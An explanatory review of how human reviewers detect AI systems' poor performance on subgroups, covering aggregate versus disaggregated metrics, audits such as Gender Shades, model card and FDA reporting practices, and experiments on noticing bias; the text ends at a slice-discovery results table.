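# How human reviewers attend to subgroup performance in AI evaluations

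## Overall scores, group scores and the people who read them

Human oversight of AI systems relies largely on test results. Someone runs the system on inputs with known answers, counts how often it gets them right, and passes the figures to people who must decide whether to release, buy, restrict or rely on it. A reviewer is anyone who judges an AI system, or its individual outputs, from evaluation results or examples. A system can do well overall and still fail often on a subgroup, meaning a part of the inputs that share a feature, such as a skin tone, a language or snowy weather. Reviewers may miss such a failure, accept it in exchange for a better overall score, or object to it but be unable to do anything about it. Their response depends a lot on the figures they see.

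### How an overall score is put together

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs that many evaluators share. *New Report* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. This is the most familiar kind of overall score, or aggregate metric, which summarizes performance across all the inputs in one figure. NIST adds that such a figure can represent either benchmark accuracy, which is how well the system does on exactly these items, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of items like them. Buyers usually want to know generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate.

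Suppose the inputs divide into groups that do not overlap. Write w_g for the share of inputs that belong to group g, and a_g for the system's accuracy on that group. The overall accuracy is then

A = Σ w_g a_g

or, in words, each group's accuracy times its share, added up. No assumption about the system goes into this. It is only a way of counting correct answers group by group before dividing by the total.

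Suppose a group makes up 5% of inputs. Model A is 97% accurate on the majority and 70% accurate on the group, while Model B is 95% accurate on both. On 10,000 inputs, the models would make the following errors.

| | Errors on the majority (9,500 inputs) | Errors on the group (500 inputs) | All errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 285 | 150 | 435 | 95.65% |
| Model B | 475 | 25 | 500 | 95.00% |
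| Model A, if its accuracy on the group falls to 40% | 285 | 300 | 585 | 94.15% |

A reader who ranks the models by overall score chooses A. Per 10,000 cases, A makes 65 fewer errors than B overall but 125 more on the group. If A's accuracy on the group then drops from 70% to 40%, its errors there double, but its overall score falls by only 1.5 points. A leads B overall as long as its accuracy on the group stays above 57%. Because the group makes up only 5% of cases, a one-point gain on the majority offsets a 19-point loss on the group.

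If all errors are equally harmful and it does not matter who bears them, A is the better model and the overall score is the right measure. But a member of the group faces a 30% chance of error whatever the overall score, and errors concentrated on the same people may do more harm than errors spread thinly. The weights are also questionable, because they depend on how many inputs of each sort the evaluators happened to collect. That mix may differ from the mix in actual use, and it need not reflect how much each group matters.

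The obvious remedy is to report each subgroup's score, a_g, as well as the overall score, A. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term disaggregated evaluation for reporting performance separately for each subgroup. A reader can then calculate the group gap, which for model A is 27 points measured from the majority's score or 25.65 points measured from the overall score. The reader can also compare worst-group performance, the score of the subgroup on which a system does worst. This is 70% for model A and 95% for model B, so the ranking reverses.

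Separate scores need enough data in each group, and groups shrink quickly as analysts combine features. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Analysts tend to omit groups that small or combine them into an "other" category, so readers of the report may never learn that anyone considered them.

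### Two cases of a hidden gap

The best-known example comes from software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels, using a six-point scale from dermatology. Buolamwini and Gebru then reported an error rate for each intersectional subgroup, meaning one defined by two or more features together, in this case gender and skin type.

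| Error rate (%) | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces in the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru remark that the products' overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would suggest that they suit everybody in the test set. A breakdown by one feature at a time would have revealed part of the problem but given a misleading picture of the rest. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned faces but hardly ever misclassified darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone did not explain its errors. Like the overall score, a group score is an average, so it can hide differences within the group.

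For Microsoft and IBM, the published overall error rate matches the sum of each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the 1,270 faces. (For Face++ the sum is 9.2%, against a published 10.0%.) The make-up of a test set can therefore change the overall rate a great deal. In IJB-A, a face benchmark from the US government, darker-skinned women are only 4.4% of the people. If the products had kept the same error rate for each group on a test set with that composition, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2% and IBM's about 5.1%, well under half of what the audit found.

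Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs could explain the errors on African portraits by looking separately at the South African parliament, whose portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on anyone else. They were cautious about the cause, allowing that dark skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

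Those products date from 2017 and the subgroups were demographic, but overall scores can also hide differences between languages in newer models. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on the same medical questions in nine languages. Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma-3-27B, had almost the same overall accuracy on multiple-choice and inference questions, at 65.0% and 65.3%. Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower in three languages with less digital text (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in six with plenty, while Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. Since every language counts equally in the overall score, those figures imply that Qwen got about 47% right in the three weaker languages, and Gemma about 59%. Overall accuracy would give a clinic in Durban, where many people speak Zulu, little help in choosing between them.

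Results also differ among the three weaker languages. Relative to English, the 14 models lost an average of 5.9 points in Thai, about as much as in Japanese or Chinese, but 28.9 in Zulu. The gap between the two sets of languages varied by model and was only 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five proprietary models, which were the most accurate in the study.

Faults in the test can also cause a gap between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 school mathematics problems on which GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The script that extracted the answers misread French number formats, and some of the questions were faulty. Fixing both shrank the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The losses in *HealMed* are harder to attribute to the test. Two medical experts fluent in both languages reviewed every translation, and their corrections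 moved the Zulu scores by 5.8 points on average, a fraction of the gap with English.

### Who the reviewers are and what each sees

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, adds people inside an organisation: operators who watch single outputs, domain experts who look at borderline cases, developers who follow a system's behaviour over time, and compliance officers. In its example, a hospital uses AI to find bleeding in head scans. The radiologist on duty reads the AI's output for one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the system's performance.

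Reviewers' access to information matters more here than their job titles. Buyers, regulators and compliance officers mostly have a report, perhaps a model card, which is a short standard document describing a model, its intended uses and its evaluation results. They see only the groups that the report's writers chose to include. In the worked example, even a conscientious regulator given only the 95.65% figure could not find the failing group.

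Developers choosing which version to release and procurement staff weighing rival bids compare two or more systems side by side. A small difference in overall score, such as the 0.65 points between A and B, can look like the only difference that matters.

Clinicians and ordinary users see individual cases, often without any scores. Someone who works through 100 outputs of model A can expect about five from the group, of which one or two will be wrong, and about three errors among the other 95. A third of the errors come from a twentieth of the cases, which is strong evidence of a pattern in 10,000 cases but very weak evidence in 100. The person must also recognise each error without an answer key. This is one reason why Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to a level of oversight where people review many decisions together, over days or weeks.

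### Noticing, weighing and acting

The same framework separates monitoring a system from intervening in it, and describes failures of both. Overseers may not detect a bad output, or they may detect it and not intervene effectively. For subgroup failures, it helps to add a step between the two. A reviewer has to notice that the system performs badly for a group, give that some weight against what the system does well, and then act on it by rejecting the system, restricting its use or overriding an output. Experiments usually measure only one of these steps.

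Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, studied whether lay people notice racial bias in an AI system. The three experiments had 769 participants, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Participants looked at versions of a prototype that reads facial expressions. In one version, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. The researchers then asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Participants had no scores for each group, so they had to find the pattern themselves.

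*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) showed 1,326 US adults, recruited online, pairs of investment models with each model's past returns for men and for women, and asked which they would invest with. One model might return 50% to everybody, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women, for a higher average of 60%. The choices show how much average return people will give up for equal treatment. Participants saw the group figures and had to work out the average themselves, whereas the usual report may print only the average. The experiment also differed from the usual report in that the disadvantaged group was half of the clients, so its lower returns affected the average much more than those of a 5% group would.

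Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people label items more accurately when they are told where an AI performs badly. They asked 225 online crowd workers to label 30 items each. The items were reviews that might be fake, satellite images or birds. Some workers had no help, and some had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw behaviour descriptions on the ten items from two subgroups where it did much worse. A behaviour description states how accurate the AI is on a particular type of case. They found that the benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were, and on whether people could supply the correct answer once they knew that the AI was wrong, for example by identifying the bird themselves.

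All three studies used lay people or crowd workers, whose plausibility as stand-ins for regulators, buyers and clinicians varies. Even for the people tested, a result about one step is weak evidence about the others. Someone may pick model A because they missed the group's failures, because they saw the failures and decided that 65 fewer errors were worth it, or because A was the only model on offer. The first case calls for a clearer report, the second for an argument about values, and the third for more authority or more options. People can also act without noticing a pattern. A careful radiologist may correct every wrong reading as it comes up and never realise that most of the patients concerned had something in common. The developers, who could retrain the system, would then hear nothing about it.

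## What evaluation reports tell reviewers about groups

Reviewers who work from a report see results only for the groups it covers, and many reports cover none. Researchers have examined thousands of documents on freely shared models and on medical devices that hospitals buy, and few of either kind give results by group. There is much less evidence on why authors leave these results out, and less still on whether readers think worse of a system whose report omits them.

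### What a model card was meant to contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a model should attach a model card of one or two pages. In "Factors", one of the template's nine sections, authors name whatever could change how well the model works, including groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as poor light. They list the factors they expect to matter and the factors they report, and explain any difference. Under "Quantitative Analyses" they give results for each factor separately and for factors in combination, with confidence intervals (ranges that show how far chance could have moved a figure) where possible. In the last section, they state whether the test data left out any relevant group.

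The precedent was medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required drug companies since 1998 to break down trial results by age, race and gender. As a precedent for reporting on combinations of features, Mitchell and colleagues cited a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Face++'s results by skin type alone would mislead a reader in the same way.

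They also filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card reports four error rates by age and gender. The model missed smiles more often in men than in women, and the share of detected smiles that were false was much higher for older men than for any other group. The card lists race and skin type as factors likely to matter but has no results for them, because the photographs weren't labeled for either. This gap is listed under the card's caveats, so readers can see which groups weren't tested.

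Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they left it to later researchers to study how readers interpret the cards.

### What published cards contain

Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model, displays each model's description as a "model card". In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used software to identify sections by keyword in all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. They found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. An evaluation section appeared in 47% of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded models.

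Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in model cards' evaluation sections by topic and found performance figures in only 26.9% of those sections, or about 4% of all cards. The figures tended to cover the whole test set. The researchers did not count the cards that gave results by group, and their software will have missed some figures, but the number of such cards must be very small.

Manual counts gave similar results. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read a random sample of 378 cards. They found a section on metrics in 6.9% of them and a section on ethical considerations in one card (0.3%). In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people check the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative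 or neutral. About 74% of the cards gave no information on evaluation, and 96% gave none on bias, risks and limitations.

These figures make practice look worse than a typical buyer would find it, because a site open to everyone fills up with models that hardly anyone uses. Even among the sentiment models, the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, so most of the 500 had almost no users. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 Hugging Face cards chosen to span different types of model and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, though a card with a single accuracy figure would count.

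Liang and colleagues tested whether fuller model cards change what users do. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after with those of 92 similar models that they left unchanged. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison models. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models.

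Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have masked an effect in the larger batch, but this explains little because the three weeks after the other upload also included Thanksgiving. Kadasi and colleagues did find that models with fuller cards have more downloads, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but popularity may lead authors to write better cards rather than the reverse. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether readers take in bad news, since a card that warned people off an unsuitable model would lower the model's downloads.

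The template fits general-purpose models less well. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance predates these models and centres on traditional machine-learning evaluation. The relevant groups are fairly obvious for a smile detector, which has one task, but harder to identify for a chatbot, which has many tasks and whose developer often does not know who is using it. Language is the easiest feature to test because developers can use a translated benchmark. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave scores by language on a translated knowledge test. Its fairness test measured whether the model falls back on stereotypes when a question mentions a social group, so a model could pass it and still serve users from that group badly.

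### What the public can read about medical devices

Medical AI is a better test of reporting, since the products are on sale and a regulator has reviewed them. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each device it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 AI devices and recorded which ones reported performance separately for different patient groups. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined those of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, but recorded only whether they described the patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 journal studies that tested commercial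 radiology products.

| | Documents | Described the patients tested | Gave results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries, 1995 to July 2023 | 4.5% gave demographic characteristics | 8.7% (by sex 7.1%, age 5.4%, race or ethnicity 2.5%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA summaries, 2024 | 43.5% gave sex, 15.5% race or ethnicity | Not counted |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 journal studies, 2010 to 2024 | 71.9% gave numbers by sex, age or race | 15.2% (by race or ethnicity 1.7%) |

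The last two columns are easy to confuse. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28.7% of the 505 devices with a clinical study had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. Those percentages are much higher than Lin's, but they leave out the 398 devices without a reported clinical study, and the information may be only the number of men and women who took part.

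A head count is worth far less than a result. Walston and colleagues worked out how little a reader can infer from one. Suppose a product has overall sensitivity S, meaning that it finds that fraction of the patients who have the disease, and a group makes up a share x of those patients. The group does worst if every missed case belongs to it, which gives

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a widely tested chest X-ray product, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If women were also 47% of the patients with the disease, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group with a 14% share, which was typical for Asian patients, sensitivity could be as low as zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or less. The same formula works for accuracy. Model A from the worked example was 70% accurate on the group, but a reader who knows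 only that the model is 95.65% accurate overall and that the group is 5% of inputs can conclude only that its accuracy on the group is at least 13%.

Reporting to the FDA has improved. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared since. Among journal studies, however, Walston and colleagues found that later ones were not significantly more likely to include results by group, and that manufacturer funding made no detectable difference. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025, of which 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that enrols patients and then follows them. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 27% of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported race or ethnicity.

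Reporting on groups is no better in Japan, where *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products gave figures by make of scanner. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon's, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across makes. So some manufacturers do break down their results by a feature that customers ask about when buying.

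FDA staff may have seen results in a submission that its public summary leaves out, but hospitals cannot count on that. Unless they run their own checks, they may have only the summary and a few journal articles.

### How teams decide which groups to test

An evaluation report can include results only for the groups that someone measured. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how companies choose those groups, through interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams built products such as text prediction, chatbots, meeting summaries and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team, then led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Every team came up with more groups than one evaluation could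 cover, and choosing among them caused more back-and-forth than any other part of the exercise.

Several participants wanted to start with the groups that could be harmed most. But most teams had no regular contact with the people affected, apart from customers and users, so they had to guess how severe the harm was. Some proposed multiplying severity by the number of users in the group, which gives small groups lower priority even when the system serves them badly. One participant asked how to weigh a very severe problem for a few users against a milder one for many, and the team had no answer.

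Three of the seven teams also discussed giving priority to groups whose problems would be easy to fix. One participant gave the example of British English, which their team had dealt with quickly, though its speakers are not the people language software serves worst. Teams also tended to favour groups for which they already had data. Others asked what would look bad in a headline or spread on social media, which favours groups that are able to draw attention to their complaints. Most teams followed their company's order of markets, which often began with English in North America. One manager worried that releasing a productivity feature two years late in some languages would widen the gap between their speakers and everyone else.

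Even teams that had chosen a group to test could struggle to do so, because privacy rules often barred them from collecting the demographic data they needed. Some teams considered asking their own employees to volunteer such data, but realized it would cover only people who, as one applied scientist put it, "type like us, talk like us".

Commercial interests also shaped the choice of what to measure. On the fraud detection team, the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms had the final say over the metric, while the people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no say.

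Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about fairness in AI, so these teams were probably more interested in the subject than most. Yet none of them discussed the first workshop's topics in the two to six weeks before the second. The study is small and covers plans rather than finished reports, but it gives readers reason to doubt that the groups in a report are the ones most at risk. They may simply be the ones that had labels available or included paying customers.

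### Prompting authors to fill the gaps

Some omissions may be due to forgetfulness, which a reminder could fix. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 model documents from companies, Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% backed the discussion with measurements. The researchers then built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one when the cursor passes over it, and links to good examples. When the user exports the card, DocML lists the sections still empty.

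The study tested the tool on 16 people who had each shared at least one machine-learning model before, and randomly gave the tool to half of them. Everyone had learned about model cards in advance. Each person received a notebook with an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places. They first had to choose between two models and complete the documentation, then build a new model and update the card. Each task was about 20 minutes long.

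Three of the eight people with the tool added something on ethics, and none of the eight without it did. This is weak evidence, because if the tool had no effect, all three would still be in the tool group one time in ten. One of the three also could not open the tool until the end of the second task because of a technical fault. What they added was far less than a table of results. They mostly noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, and in one case what it might mean for two particular groups. The tool did not improve accuracy either, as its users corrected 9 of the 24 planted contradictions and the others corrected 10.

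Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study such nudges, because they had just reminded both halves of the participants about model cards, which could have hidden a larger effect. But a reminder can only prompt authors to report what they know, and the teams Madaio studied often lacked the data.

Two newer proposals differ on whether reporting results by group should be compulsory. *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards", which would require these results, whereas model cards only recommend them. Authors would also have to report how much results vary because of randomness in a model's answers, and how often the model refuses to answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a format that lets evaluators fill in what they can and displays the results differently to different kinds of reader. This more permissive format is more likely to be widely adopted, but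 it still lets authors decide whether to report results by group.

### How readers treat a missing result

Gaps in evaluation reports would matter less if readers treated them as a warning, but psychologists have reason to think they do not. Omission neglect is the tendency to judge something on the information provided and allow too little for what is missing. In an early demonstration, *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems", and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version without several of the main branches. They should have added all the missing failures to "all other problems" but added only a small part of them, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

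Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and their colleagues applied the idea to consumer psychology in the 1990s. In their experiments, people rated a product after reading a description that left out features a careful buyer would want to know about. Readers often formed strong, confident opinions anyway, but became more moderate when something drew their attention to the gap, such as a fuller description of a rival product. In *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (2006), Kardes and colleagues found that it also helped to have people think about their criteria before they read the description.

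Nobody caused the gap deliberately in those experiments, but whoever writes an evaluation report may know the missing result and choose not to publish it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied that situation as a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first earned more when the guess was high, the second when it was accurate. In theory, the guesser should take silence to mean a low number, because a player with a high number would reveal it. In practice, players withheld low numbers, and guessers guessed too high when they did. If buyers of AI systems behave the same way, a developer with a poor result for one group has an incentive to leave it out.

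It is not certain that reviewers overlook missing group results. Nobody seems to have published a test of omission neglect on AI evaluation reports, and the download experiment does not amount to one. A procurement officer with a checklist may be more likely to notice the gap than a student rating a camera, although expertise did not help the mechanics much. A direct test would be easy to run. Some reviewers would see a model's overall score alone, some the same score with a note that nobody had tested particular groups, and some the score with the group results. If the note changed the ratings, a plain statement of the gap, like the one on the smile detector's card, would be worth requiring even where authors have no group results to report. In the meantime, buyers can write down the groups they care about before they open the report.

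## Whether reviewers spot a failing group from examples

Reviewers can still look at a system's outputs when a report gives no results by group. Developers read samples, buyers try a demonstration, and clinicians see the AI's answers for one patient after another. Whether they notice a failing group depends first on how many of its failures they see, and they see few when the group is small.

### What a hundred cases can show

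In the worked example, 100 random outputs of model A contain, on average, only one or two failures on the 5% group and about three on everybody else. Each case has a 1.5% chance of being a failure on the group (0.05 × 0.30), so a reviewer who reads 100 cases has a 78% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.985^100). The chance of seeing two or more, the fewest that could suggest a pattern, is 44%. To have a 95% chance of seeing two or more, a reviewer would need to read about 315 cases.

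This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error and knows which group to watch. Model B, which has a 5% error rate for everyone, would show two or more failures on the group in only 2.6% of samples of 100, so a reviewer who already suspected the group could take two failures as fair evidence of a gap. But if the reviewer has no group in mind and would notice any of 20 unrelated features, each present in 5% of cases, there is more than one chance in three that at least one of them will appear in two or more errors by luck, even with model B.

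Choosing the cases deliberately works much better. Twenty cases from the group alone would contain about six errors by model A and one by model B. But a reviewer has to suspect a problem with the group before collecting those cases, unless the system shows users its accuracy on each type of case.

### Skewed training data and biased output

The three experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* gave lay people a much more obvious pattern to find. Chen, Jang and Sundar made 12 versions of their facial-expression prototype. The first experiment paired race with emotion. The second left a race out, for example by showing only white faces in both categories. The third compared five versions: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, and faces whose race was unrelated to emotion. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, and the researchers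 recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants for the third.

Most participants noticed no bias in the training data. According to Penn State, they mostly began to suspect it when they saw the AI misread Black faces and read white ones correctly. Once they had seen biased output, they ignored the training data and judged the system by its results.

The experiments can't quite establish Sundar's interpretation that people failed to see a pattern in the data they were shown, because the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. To answer "no" from the training data alone, a participant had to notice the pattern and also know that an AI trained on such data may learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. Someone who saw the pattern but didn't know this would give the same answer as someone who saw no pattern. Participants who saw biased output didn't need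 this knowledge, because the errors themselves were the unequal treatment.

People react to very little biased output. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested a similar prototype on 430 adults, about 80% of them white. In one group, 144 participants saw the AI read two white faces correctly and two Black faces wrongly, while another 140 saw it read all four correctly. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the AI favoured white people, disfavoured Black people and was racially biased. Ratings averaged 4.07 after the biased output and 1.70 after the fair output, a difference of 1.75 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

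Chen and Sundar conclude that users will form a strong opinion about an AI's racial bias even if it fails only once or twice. The ratings look milder, because 4 on the scale means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Such caution was reasonable, since an AI with no racial bias that misread two of the four faces would misread both Black faces one time in six. The rating statements also mentioned race, so they measured whether participants accepted a suggestion of bias, which they might not have thought of themselves.

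In the same experiment, participants who saw accurately labeled training data found the data more credible, and those who found it credible were more willing to follow the AI's advice, even after seeing it misread both Black faces. Chen and Sundar suggest that some participants thought the errors were a one-off. Participants' confidence in the AI's competence was still lower after these errors, at about 3.6 out of 7 however credible they found the data, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 after fair output. In a related experiment with 597 participants, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity among the faces in the training data, or among the people who labeled them, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. Model cards describe training far more often than results, so they may reassure readers without giving them the evidence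 to check whether the AI performs well.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

In the third of the 2025 experiments, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, though often only when the sad faces were Black. They may have been better at detecting bias, or they may have needed less evidence before calling something biased. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, show how to tell these apart using signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. It measures a person's sensitivity as

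d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of truly biased cases that the person flags, F is the share of fair cases that the person flags by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who flags 84% of biased systems and 16% of fair ones has a sensitivity of about 2. So does a reviewer who flags 98% of biased systems and 50% of fair ones. The second reviewer has a lower threshold but is no better at telling the systems apart. A study that included only biased systems would wrongly rank that reviewer higher.

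Jakob and colleagues tested whether people could spot biased pay decisions at an imaginary company. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a raise, based on three performance scores. They then reviewed many decisions, each shown with the employee's name and portrait, and flagged those they suspected of bias. Some decisions followed the rule, while others denied a deserved raise or granted an undeserved one. People flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, mostly because they had a lower threshold for flagging decisions that hurt someone. Their threshold also varied with stereotypes about who suffers discrimination. In a pilot study, men were more sensitive than women to gender bias, the opposite of what one would expect if experiencing discrimination made people better at detecting it.

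The results for Black participants look more like a lower threshold for objecting than better detection in general. Data that pairs Black faces with happiness and white faces with sadness ties emotion to race just as closely as the reverse, so someone who was better at spotting the link would object to both. Black participants objected mainly when the data associated their own group with sadness, and they were right to, since the data was skewed. An organisation that wants a first screening for group failures may prefer reviewers with a low threshold, provided that someone checks what they flag. But these reviewers will also raise more false alarms, and the facial-expression results do not show how many.

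### One piece of evidence at a time

Clinicians and users see an AI's outputs one at a time, which makes patterns harder to spot. In psychology studies that Gilbert describes in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, students examined an imaginary company that underpaid women in all ten departments. Half saw the sex, performance and salary data for every department in one table, and half saw the same data one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to notice the discrimination.

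The size of the gap matters too. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (Rutte and colleagues, 1994) also used ten departments. People easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less, but found it harder when that sex earned more, though not as much more as its qualifications deserved. An AI that misreads every Black face and no white one resembles the first case. Model A is closer to the second, because it is right about most members of the group and no single case looks unfair.

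Some reviewers try to save time by reading only the errors, which can mislead them in another way. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see who was accepted or who was rejected. People expect the groups to be equally represented in whichever set they see, and they overlook what they could work out about the other set. The effect held for Americans, Asians and Europeans, and for discrimination by gender, race and political views. If reviewers treat AI errors the same way, those who read only model A's errors would think the majority was worse off, because the group accounts for 34% of the errors and they would expect an even split. They would need to compare that 34% with the group's 5% share of the inputs, which the errors alone don't show.

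### Naming the group behind a set of errors

Slice discovery software helps developers by searching a model's errors for subgroups nobody had defined in advance. It groups similar inputs on which the model often fails into clusters called slices. A person then has to say what the inputs in each slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right.

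Researchers trained a small image-recognition network to find objects in everyday photographs and chose five of those objects to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced four sets of photographs, or slices, per object, for a total of 40. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 sets by picking the model's errors at random. Each set had 20 photographs, with the model's errors outlined in red. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 sets without knowing where the sets came from, and three students saw each set. For each set, a student wrote down a type of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. This produced 180 hypotheses.

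To check a student's hypothesis, the researchers used software to rank all the photographs of the object by how well they matched the student's description. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that fitted, whether or not the model had got them wrong. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object.

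They could check only 136 of the 180 hypotheses this way, because the others had fewer than 15 matching photographs. With a different search method they could check 160, so the search may explain some of the shortfall. But the problem will be common with small groups, because a reviewer can be right about a rare type of input and have too few examples to prove it.

The share of correct hypotheses depended heavily on the method of checking.

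| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, compared with 100 typical photographs of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Same matches, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Different search for matches, compared with all photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

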